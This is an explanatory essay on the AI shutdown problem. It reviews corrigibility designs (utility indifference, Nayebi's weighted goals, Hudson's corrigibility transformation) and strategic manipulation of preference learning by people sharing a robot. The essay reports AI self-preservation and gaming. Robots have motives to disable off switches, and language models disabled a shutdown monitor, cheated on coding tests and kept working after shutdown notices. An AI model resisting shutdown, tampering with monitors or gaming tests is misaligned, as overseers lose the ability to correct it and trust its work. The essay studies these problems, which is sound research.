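Yudkowsky adds an option that the off-switch game leaves out. The AI could refuse to be switched off, find out whether people want paperclips or staples, and then make those. The AI estimates that this is better than handing over to people who may be less efficient. People get what they want in the end if it is one of these two things. If they want neither, the AI finishes learning with a wrong answer, and under its model, a press of the switch can no longer give it new information.

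Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch paper, replied that the AI would still let people switch it off. He describes it as starting from a weak prior, which spreads probability widely, and gradually converging. This works only if the robot never gives the true reward function zero probability, because Bayes' rule can't raise a probability from zero. The convergence result that Milli and colleagues use has the same condition.

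Giving a small probability to an error can be enough for the robot to correct it. Suppose the coffee robot allows a 1 percent chance that its programmer got the signs wrong under B and C. The probability that crossing is bad then starts at 0.003. If the robot treats each stop as an independent choice, three stops in a row raise that probability to 0.55, and the robot stays off the rug.

But a 1 percent chance of error gives the robot little reason to keep the switch working until then. On a single errand, waiting for a person who is right 88 percent of the time is worthwhile only if the chance of a sign error exceeds 40 percent. A wide prior is therefore most useful in a robot that can't disable its switch.

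Making the prior wide enough is also difficult. Carey argues that the robot would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, which would take far too much computation. Designers would have to rely on approximations, which could also contain errors. A wide prior also doesn't enable the robot to distinguish a person who needs a clean rug from one who falsely believes that wheels will mark it.

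Russell and Yudkowsky agree that a rule for learning values should be easier to write than the values themselves. Russell compares this to writing a program that finds square roots instead of working out the root of a trillion-digit number by hand. Yudkowsky accepts that using such a rule is progress towards a machine that gets human values right, but not towards one that people can stop when the rule is wrong. How much this objection matters depends on how likely designers are to get the rule wrong and notice only once the robot is running.

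### Why a robot might not value the answer

A robot can have the right hypotheses and still gain nothing by asking. Neth questions the assumptions behind the theorem on the value of free information, which I. J. Good proved in 1967. The theorem assumes that the decision-maker maximises expected value and is certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and that learning does not change its options or what it values.

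Designers may have good reasons to depart from these assumptions. They might want a robot to give extra weight to the worst outcomes, as many people do. Such a robot also gives extra weight to the risk that evidence will mislead it, so it may prefer not to receive evidence at all. A robot that uses ranges of probabilities, because it knows too little to choose exact ones, can also avoid information.

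Exact Bayesian updating is also too hard to compute in many realistic problems, so robots have to approximate it. Neth argues that an advanced robot would realise that its updating might go wrong. If it gives this any nonzero probability, it will in some situations expect to do better by turning down free information.

These points apply more to a robot that hears a person's answer and then decides what to do than to one with a mechanical off switch. In the off-switch game, the person's decision takes effect directly, so the robot doesn't have to update its beliefs correctly to stop. It still has to choose beforehand whether to leave the switch alone, and a robot that weighs risks differently may decide not to.

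Neth also objects that the robot may misread the person. In his example, an assistant called Rob is thinking of booking a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking her first is worth 40.5 if Alice answers correctly and Rob hears her correctly.

If Rob mistakes "yes" for "no" or the reverse with probability e, asking is worth 40.5 − 41e, so an error rate of just over 1.2 percent makes asking worse than booking. When Rob is less confident and considers values from −40 to 60, booking is worth 10 and asking 18, and asking stays better up to an error rate of about 31 percent. A poor microphone could therefore stop a confident robot from asking but have little effect on whether a less confident one asks.

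None of these theorems describes today's language models, because developers do not build them as assistance-game agents.

### Making the switch override the robot

Some designers want a robot to accept a stop whatever it infers. A 2015 paper by Nate Soares and others, *Corrigibility*, set the standard for this work. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, restates its five requirements. The robot should

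- shut down when someone asks it to
- not try to prevent the request
- not try to cause its own shutdown
- build only robots that also obey shutdown requests
- otherwise pursue its ordinary goal

The simplest mechanism is a switch that overrides the robot's decision. With this switch, the person in Carey's game can order the safe act and override the robot if it does anything else. She gets 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9. The override works no matter how wrong the robot's reward function is, as long as the robot can't avoid the switch.

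Carey next lets the robot take a path on which the switch doesn't work. The faulty robot takes this path because a person who sometimes makes mistakes might otherwise shut it down. The designer could try to remove this motive by rewarding the robot for shutting down.

Stuart Armstrong proposed utility indifference in 2010. Under this scheme, when someone presses the switch, the robot receives as much reward as it would have expected from carrying on. If the coffee robot expects 2 points from its errand, it also gets 2 points for halting, so a press no longer lowers its reward. Carey tests a simple version of this scheme and a cruder one that gives a fixed reward for halting.

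| Payment for shutting down | Effect of avoiding the switch on the robot's reward | Value of the game to the person |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Negative |
| 100 points | None | 0, because working robots shut down too |
| What the robot expected from carrying on | Loses 0.01 | 0.9 |
| What the robot expected from carrying on | Gains 0.01 | Negative |

With utility indifference, a difference of 0.02 points determines whether the person can stop the robot. A robot might gain the extra 0.01 by using the switch's wiring for something else. It could also remove the parts that let it shut down, or build another robot without them.

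Making the robot exactly indifferent to avoiding the switch doesn't solve the problem either, because its choice is then undefined. If the designer lets the person break every tie, the robot has to defer wherever it could shut down, and loses most of its independence. Carey leaves the problem unsolved, but suggests a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately. Even if the rest of the system has the wrong reward function, prior or list of actions, it should have no reason to remove the module and a slight reason to keep it.

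### Ranking obedience above the task

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, explain why a fixed reward for shutting down fails. If the value of shutting down is simply added to the value of the task, it is the same whether or not anyone has asked for a shutdown. They make that value depend on what the person says, and give obedience to a shutdown instruction absolute priority, so no amount of task reward can justify evading it. However, a robot can't easily learn such a ranking from people's preferences, so designers probably have to build it in.

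Nayebi gets a similar ranking from ordinary numbers. He scores the robot separately on five goals and adds the scores with weights α₁ to α₅, from largest to smallest:

1. waiting for the person's decision
2. keeping the off switch usable
3. telling the truth
4. avoiding irreversible effects
5. doing the task

The robot scores +1 on the first goal if it waits, and −1 if it acts at once or switches itself off. If the task reward lies between −B and B, the first weight must satisfy

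α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + B × α₅

For the rug plan, B is 2. Suppose α₃ is 10, α₄ is 9 and α₅ is 1, so α₁ must be more than 16.5. If α₁ is 17, acting at once instead of waiting loses 34 points. Acting at once could gain at most 20 points for truthfulness, 9 for avoiding irreversible effects and 4 for the task, or 33 in all, so the robot always waits.

Nayebi proves that this holds in a single round of the off-switch game, whatever each side knows and however badly the person judges. Inference alone doesn't guarantee this, because giving the person more information can make a robot wait less. He extends the result to many rounds and to robots that create other robots. If the robot has learned its goals imperfectly, the bound on its chance of failure grows with the errors and shrinks as the margins between the weights grow. The margin above is only 1 point, so with a combined error of 0.05, the bound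 can't rule out failure in 5 percent of rounds.

The drawback is that the robot waits even when it shouldn't, such as when the person judges its plans by flipping a coin. In the file example from Garber and colleagues, the assistant would also ask before running legacy code, though running it immediately is better on average.

Nayebi also shows that accepting correction and doing good are logically independent. To prove that his design benefits the person, he has to assume that she stops the robot whenever stopping looks better on the information she has. No general procedure can decide whether a robot that someone has tampered with will ever disobey, although auditors can efficiently check its behaviour over a fixed number of steps.

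### Removing the reward for resisting

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, starts from an existing goal and changes how the robot scores its actions. The method covers any change to the robot's goal that people request through an approved channel, including shutdown. It has four steps:

1. Let the robot refuse a request at no cost, so that it has no reason to spend effort on preventing one.
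2. Estimate how valuable each action would be under the original goal if the robot refused every request.
3. Give the robot that value as its reward for choosing the action, whether it refuses or accepts, plus a small bonus δ for accepting.
4. Make the robot consider only this immediate reward, so that it gains nothing by protecting its future goals.

Suppose the coffee robot's errand is worth 2 points, the robot has a 30 percent chance of being stopped, and disabling the switch first would lose 0.5 points. The table uses δ = 0.1.

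| What the robot does | Value under the original goal | Reward under the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| Goes straight there, refuses any stop | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Goes straight there, accepts any stop | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Disables the switch first, refuses any stop | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Disables the switch first, accepts any stop | 1.5 | 1.6 |

The robot now goes straight to the desk and accepts a stop if one comes. Hudson proves that the method makes nearly any goal open to correction, as long as the original goal doesn't include preserving itself. Until someone asks for a change, the robot performs as well as before. It also has no incentive to resist a stop halfway through an action.

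In a simulated grid, robots trained this way usually went to their target and accepted shutdown signals from the approved channel. Robots trained with ordinary rewards, with bonuses for being shut down or with a built-in rule to accept every signal almost never behaved as Hudson intended. He also gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and told them that a monitor would shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. The models disabled the monitor 73 percent of the time when the instructions mentioned a way to do so, and 1 percent of the time when the instructions described the transformed goal.

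They still cheated about 92 percent of the time, because the method doesn't improve the original goal. It also doesn't discourage the robot from blocking a stop when doing so has no downside for it, so designers must give tampering at least a slight downside. A robot might also block a stop by accident, or do serious damage before anyone asks it to stop. Hudson's extension to robots that build other robots assumes a known list of the actions that would create robots that can't be corrected, and nobody can yet write that list in full.

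### Which stops a robot should accept

The designs above mostly treat every valid shutdown request alike. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, asks designers to first say when they want a robot to comply. He is mainly concerned with agents whose actions would lead to a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction if they were not shut down. If an agent continues a harmless task after an unexplained shutdown notice, that is little evidence of what it would do in such a case.

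Thorstad also argues that some proofs of shutdown resistance leave out how the request itself can change what the agent prefers. Elliott Thornley proved in 2024 that, under certain assumptions, an agent that prefers to keep running will try to prevent its off switch from being pressed. Thorstad compares such an agent to his dog, who would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement but drops it when told to. In the rug example, a single stop turns crossing from the robot's best plan into its worst.

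This reply depends on the robot learning the right thing from the request. The robot with the mistyped rewards assigns crossing a value of 2 both before and after a stop. Thorstad thinks anyone who predicts catastrophic resistance must show that agents will be badly confused about human wishes, or indifferent to them, even after an emphatic warning. Carey's example shows that such confusion is possible, but not how common it is.

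A clear request with a reason also seems to help. Thorstad discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and others in which three language models from 2025 kept solving maths problems after a shutdown notice in 88 to 95 percent of runs. In a later test of three leading models, the resistance disappeared when researchers either explained how to comply or gave a reason for the shutdown. These were simple text tasks in which nobody could be harmed, so they are weak evidence about robots or catastrophes.

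Thorstad also argues that designing agents to accept shutdown can considerably reduce their performance. One approach, based on Thornley's work, trains an agent to have no preference between shorter and longer lives, so it gains nothing by postponing shutdown. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short game, or extend the game and collect ten. An agent trained this way chooses between the two lengths at random and averages 5.5 coins, while an ordinary agent extends the game and collects ten.

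The same indifference could be fine in a coffee robot but harmful in one that has to keep a greenhouse warm overnight. The greenhouse owner would want the robot to plug itself in if that would prevent an automatic power-off at midnight, but she would also want it to stop when she presses the switch. The designer has to write down the difference between these two kinds of shutdown before choosing a mechanism.

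## When people give feedback to steer the learner

A person who shares the robot's aim has no reason to mislead it. If she looks ahead when she gives feedback, she does so to teach. That can change when several people share one robot. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the assistance game to a robot that tries to maximise the combined reward of several people, each of whom cares only about their own. The game is then no longer fully cooperative, and someone may get more of what they want by misrepresenting their preferences.

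When people give feedback to steer the learner, using the Boltzmann model can lead to wrong inferences about their preferences, because a strategic person's best signal may not be the option they like most and depends on what everyone else has said.

### Averages and medians

Suppose three people share a robot with a single speed setting. They want it to move at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9 metres per second, and the robot uses the average of the speeds they report.

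| Reports | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.5, 0.9 (everyone is honest) | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 0.4, 0.5, 1.8 (the third person exaggerates) | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| −1.1, 0.5, 1.8 (the first person retaliates) | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The third person calculates the report of 1.8 as 3 × 0.9 − 0.4 − 0.5. The first person can do the same calculation, so if the robot accepts any number, the exaggeration never ends. If it accepts only reports from 0 to 1, the first person reports 0, the third reports 1, and the second reports 0.5 and gets that speed. The robot chooses a reasonable speed but badly misjudges what two of the three people want.

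With the median, nobody gains by lying. The third person can report any number above 0.5 without changing the result, and a report below 0.5 only slows the robot down. The same reasoning applies in reverse to the first person, and the second already has the speed they want. This holds as long as each person likes speeds less as they get further from their favourite in either direction.

The median does not reflect how much people care. Even if 0.5 made the robot useless to the third person and the others hardly noticed its speed, the median would still be 0.5. The robot must also count each person only once. If the third person can submit 0.9 three times, the median of the five reports is 0.9.

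The median also loses its protection against misreporting when settings constrain each other. Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, give an example in which five people divide 100 units of money among three projects. The medians for the projects are 10, 10 and 60, which add up to only 80, so the rule scales them up to 12.5, 12.5 and 75. One person wants 20, 20 and 60. If she reports 35, 35 and 30, the medians become 10, 10 and 30, and scaling them up gives her what she wants. A robot that used this rule to divide its hours between cooking, laundry and cleaning would have the same weakness.

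### What one strategic person can do to a learned policy

Robots usually infer preferences from many comparisons instead of asking people for a number. Kleine Buening and colleagues study this case with k people, who each compare n pairs of trajectories that the designer chose in advance. Each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features, and honest answers follow the Boltzmann model. A strategic person answers as though they had different weights. The designer wants the policy with the highest average reward across the k people.

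One of their examples has two people and two features, which could be speed and quietness. The first person cares only about speed and the second only about quietness. Plan A scores 0.5 on both features, while plan B scores 0.75 on speed and 0 on quietness. If both people are honest, A is worth 1 in total and B is worth 0.75, so the system chooses A. If the first person pretends to dislike quietness as much as they like speed, A's apparent total falls to 0.5 while B's is still 0.75, so the system switches to B. The first person's reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second person's falls from 0.5 to 0.

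The harm to the group can be far larger than the strategic person's gain. In another example, everyone except one person benefits from plan A, which is worth almost 1 in total. That person gets nothing from A and 0.01 from plan B. Plan B also scores highly on a feature that nobody cares about, so this person claims to care about it a lot. The system chooses B, and the total falls from almost 1 to 0.01. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that an existing method for combining people's preferences can fail this badly with one strategic person, no matter how many comparisons it has.

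A method is strategyproof if no one can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method can do k times worse than the best policy. Their proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem about voting and its extension to rules that use chance. With three or more possible outcomes, a strategyproof rule must follow one fixed person, restrict the outcome to a fixed pair, or choose at random between rules of these kinds.

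Suppose the robot always follows one member of a household of five. That person's favourite plan is worth 1 to them and nothing to the others, while their second choice is worth almost 1 to everyone. The robot picks the favourite, which gives a total value of 1, when the second choice would have given almost 5. This is a worst case, and a household whose members want similar things would lose much less.

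### The pessimistic median

To get around this limit, Kleine Buening and colleagues add assumptions and accept a small incentive to lie. Their method, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has four steps. (An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that best fits the data.)

1. Estimate each person's weights from that person's own comparisons.
2. Work out which other weights the comparisons can't rule out.
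3. Take the median weight for each feature, for every combination of people's plausible weights.
4. Score each policy by the lowest value that any of these medians gives it, and choose the policy with the highest score.

With d features, the most that a person can gain by lying is of the order of

κ × √(d / n)

where κ is large if the person's comparisons say little about some of the policies the robot might adopt. The gain shrinks as n grows, but it doesn't vanish for any finite n, because estimation errors can change the sign of a median close to zero.

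If everyone is honest, the average reward falls short of the best possible by at most the order of

√(d / k) + κ* × k × √(d / n)

where κ* is like κ but concerns only the best policy. The first term is there because the median differs from the average, and it shrinks only as more people take part. The guarantee therefore suits a company with hundreds of labellers better than a household of three. The second term contains k, so doubling the number of people means quadrupling the comparisons each one makes, just to keep that term the same.

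The method also requires that the robot can raise or lower each feature without affecting the others. The best policy then depends only on whether each median weight is positive or negative, so exaggerating a weight achieves nothing. A robot that gets noisier as it speeds up does not meet this condition. Kleine Buening and colleagues supported the method with proofs but did not test it on people.

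Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, ask which rules for combining preferences are strategyproof, setting aside how to estimate those preferences. They show that every such rule is equivalent to offering each person a menu that depends only on the other people's reports and giving them their favourite item on it. In the speed example, the third person's menu under the median runs from 0.4 to 0.5. If they want 0.9, their best option is 0.5, which they get by reporting honestly.

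They describe two practical rules of this kind for systems that choose between two options at a time. The system can hold a vote on each choice and count only which option each person prefers, so claiming a stronger preference has no effect. Or it can pick one person at random and follow their wishes. If the shared robot picked a person at random for each errand, its speed would average 0.6 over time, which is also the average of the honest reports. The third person would have no reason to report 1.8, because one errand in three would then be much too fast.

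### Whether people really do this

The music experiment in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* had two five-minute listening sessions. The researchers recruited 750 people and analysed data from 657 of them. They told half the participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about the general public's taste. Before the second session, they told a random third that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another third that it would give more weight to listening time. The rest got neither message. The music player chose songs at random throughout, so differences in behaviour could not come from better recommendations.

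People who thought likes and dislikes mattered most used them on 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for people who thought listening time mattered most. Those who expected personal recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than those who didn't, and skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds.

In a survey afterwards, about 47 percent described adapting their behaviour to influence algorithms in daily life. That figure is rough, because ChatGPT classified the answers and its results varied widely over ten runs. One participant had given a thumbs-up to a song they disliked, hoping to hear more rock.

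The experiment is better evidence that people plan ahead when giving feedback than that their goals conflict with the recommender's. The listener who praised a bad song wanted good recommendations, which the recommender was also meant to provide. People who expected recommendations had more to gain from using the information about how the algorithm worked, but they did not respond to it more strongly, which also fits the strategic explanation poorly.

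Voting experiments come closer to a dispute over a shared robot. Puppe and Rollmann had groups of five divide a budget among three projects, using either the average or the scaled median of their votes. Under the average, people mostly voted for extremes when the best strategy was easy to see. Under the median, they voted honestly more often, though less often than theory suggests, and the groups got better results overall. Some participants could have gained from a trick like the one with 35, 35 and 30, but none found it.

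People don't always manipulate a vote when they can. Kube and Puppe (2009), in *(When and how) do voters try to manipulate?*, studied Borda elections, in which an option earns points according to how high each voter ranks it. A voter can hurt a favourite's main rival by ranking it last. Few participants did this, even when they knew what the others wanted, but manipulation rose significantly when they could also see the others' votes. A robot that shows some people's ratings to others who haven't yet submitted theirs may therefore encourage manipulation.

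The result is relevant to learning from comparisons because *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reports that when standard preference learning ignores differences between people, it implicitly combines their answers using the Borda rule.

Designers may also fail to notice manipulated labels. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, corrupted some of the labels used to train reward models. Halving the reward signal required corrupting between a sixth and a third of the labels, but the usual accuracy measure hardly changed even then. One person in a household of three can supply a third of the labels. Strategic raters, which the study did not test, might need to corrupt fewer because they would choose which answers to falsify.

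### When a lie costs something

People can also exaggerate through demonstrations and corrections. Fickinger and colleagues consider a robot that matches the average features of everyone's demonstrations. As in the speed example, a person's best strategy is to multiply the features they want by the number of people, subtract the total of what the others have demonstrated, and demonstrate the result. In a later paper with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) show that a computer can find such a demonstration quickly, so the difficulty of the calculation does little to prevent exaggeration.

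They cite Microsoft's chatbot Tay as a real example. In 2016, users trained it to make racist comments in less than a day by sending it many extreme messages.

Sending a tweet to Tay had almost no consequences for the sender, but people who demonstrate a task often have to live with the result, which gives lying a downside. In an example from Fickinger and colleagues, three voters choose among three options, and the most popular option wins. If voters care only about which option wins, a voter can benefit from lying under a third of the preferences they might have. When each voter also receives the option they vote for, that share falls to a ninth.

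Exaggerating a physical correction has a similar downside. In the example with the mug and the laptop, the coffee drinker's push added 0.8 to the weight on clearance. If she had pushed until clearance was 1, the robot would have added 1.4. But she would have had to push harder and put up with the mug being further away than she wanted. Exaggeration is more attractive if the robot will repeat the task a hundred times, because she would benefit every time from a single exaggerated push.

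A person gives something up by stopping the robot only if they wanted it to finish its task. The coffee drinker loses her coffee if she interrupts the robot's errand to teach it something, but her flatmate, who wants the robot for his laundry, loses nothing and gets the robot sooner.

### Whose stop is it?

The flatmate's press may be honest, since he prefers the halted trajectory to the planned one, as the usual grounding implies. The robot goes wrong when it attributes his choice to the coffee drinker.

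Suppose the robot tries to cross the rug, and someone presses the switch. The coffee drinker can only stop the robot or do nothing, and she chooses according to the Boltzmann model with β = 1. Her flatmate presses the switch 90 percent of the time, whatever the coffee drinker wants. The table shows what the robot should conclude about the coffee drinker if the same person is at the switch each time. A means that the rug doesn't matter to her, B that it must stay clean, and C that she doesn't want the errand.

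| Who the robot thinks is at the switch | A, B, C after one stop | A, B, C after three stops |
|---|---|---|
| The coffee drinker | 0.24, 0.51, 0.25 | 0.01, 0.66, 0.33 |
| Either of them, at even odds beforehand | 0.57, 0.29, 0.14 | 0.55, 0.30, 0.15 |
| Her flatmate | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 |

A robot that doesn't know who pressed the switch is less likely to jump to conclusions, but the same uncertainty can keep it from learning what she wants. Even if she stopped it three times, a robot that can't tell her from the flatmate still thinks she probably doesn't mind the rug. One stop also raises the probability that the flatmate is at the switch from 0.5 to 0.72, because he presses it more readily than she does.

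Unlike a doorbell, the flatmate can adapt. If he learns that the robot discounts presses made when he is alone in the kitchen, he can wait to press until the coffee drinker walks in.

A designer can look for a motive by comparing mornings when the flatmate has laundry waiting with mornings when he doesn't. If someone stops the coffee errand on nine in ten laundry mornings and one in ten of the others, the stops probably have little to do with rugs. Laundry baskets blocking the hall could produce the same pattern, so the designer should also ask why the errand was stopped.

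### Which remedies carry over to stops

Ratings affect only what a system learns, whereas a stop signal also ends the errand immediately. A better learning rule can therefore prevent the flatmate from misleading the robot, but he can still stop the errand.

| Remedy for strategic ratings | Use in learning from stops | Use in deciding whether to halt |
|---|---|---|
| Model each person separately | Works if the robot knows who pressed | None: the switch should work for everyone |
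| Take a median or a vote | Works if several people judge the same plan | Unsafe: only one person may have seen the danger |
| Follow one person at random | Can settle whose wishes guide an errand | Unsafe: the robot would ignore some presses |
| Count each person once | Stops repeated presses from adding weight | Unsafe: a second press must work too |
| Use payments | Possible for later questions about a stop | Unsafe: a charge would discourage urgent stops |

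*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes two families of payment schemes. One makes it unprofitable to manipulate how a system combines several people's reward models. The other, known as peer prediction, uses payments to encourage honest opinions when nobody can check the right answer. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many real applications. Peer prediction also needs several people to judge the same thing, and often only one person sees what happens just before a stop.

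Voting works better after the event. The robot could show everyone in the household the same planned route across the rug and ask whether it should be allowed. Each person would vote once, so a single button press would no longer decide the rule for future errands. The coffee drinker's vote should still count for more if it is her rug, but the household must decide that, since the robot can't infer it from button presses.

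Changing what happens after a stop can remove much of the flatmate's motive for pressing the switch without weakening the switch itself. He gains by pressing it if stopping the coffee errand frees the robot for his laundry. If the robot instead stays halted until the coffee drinker releases it, pressing only delays his laundry, and he would do better to book a time. This rule needs an exception for hazards, because she might restart the robot without knowing why he stopped it. The robot should show her that someone else pressed the switch and give him a way to report a danger, and somebody should check any reported danger before the robot moves again.
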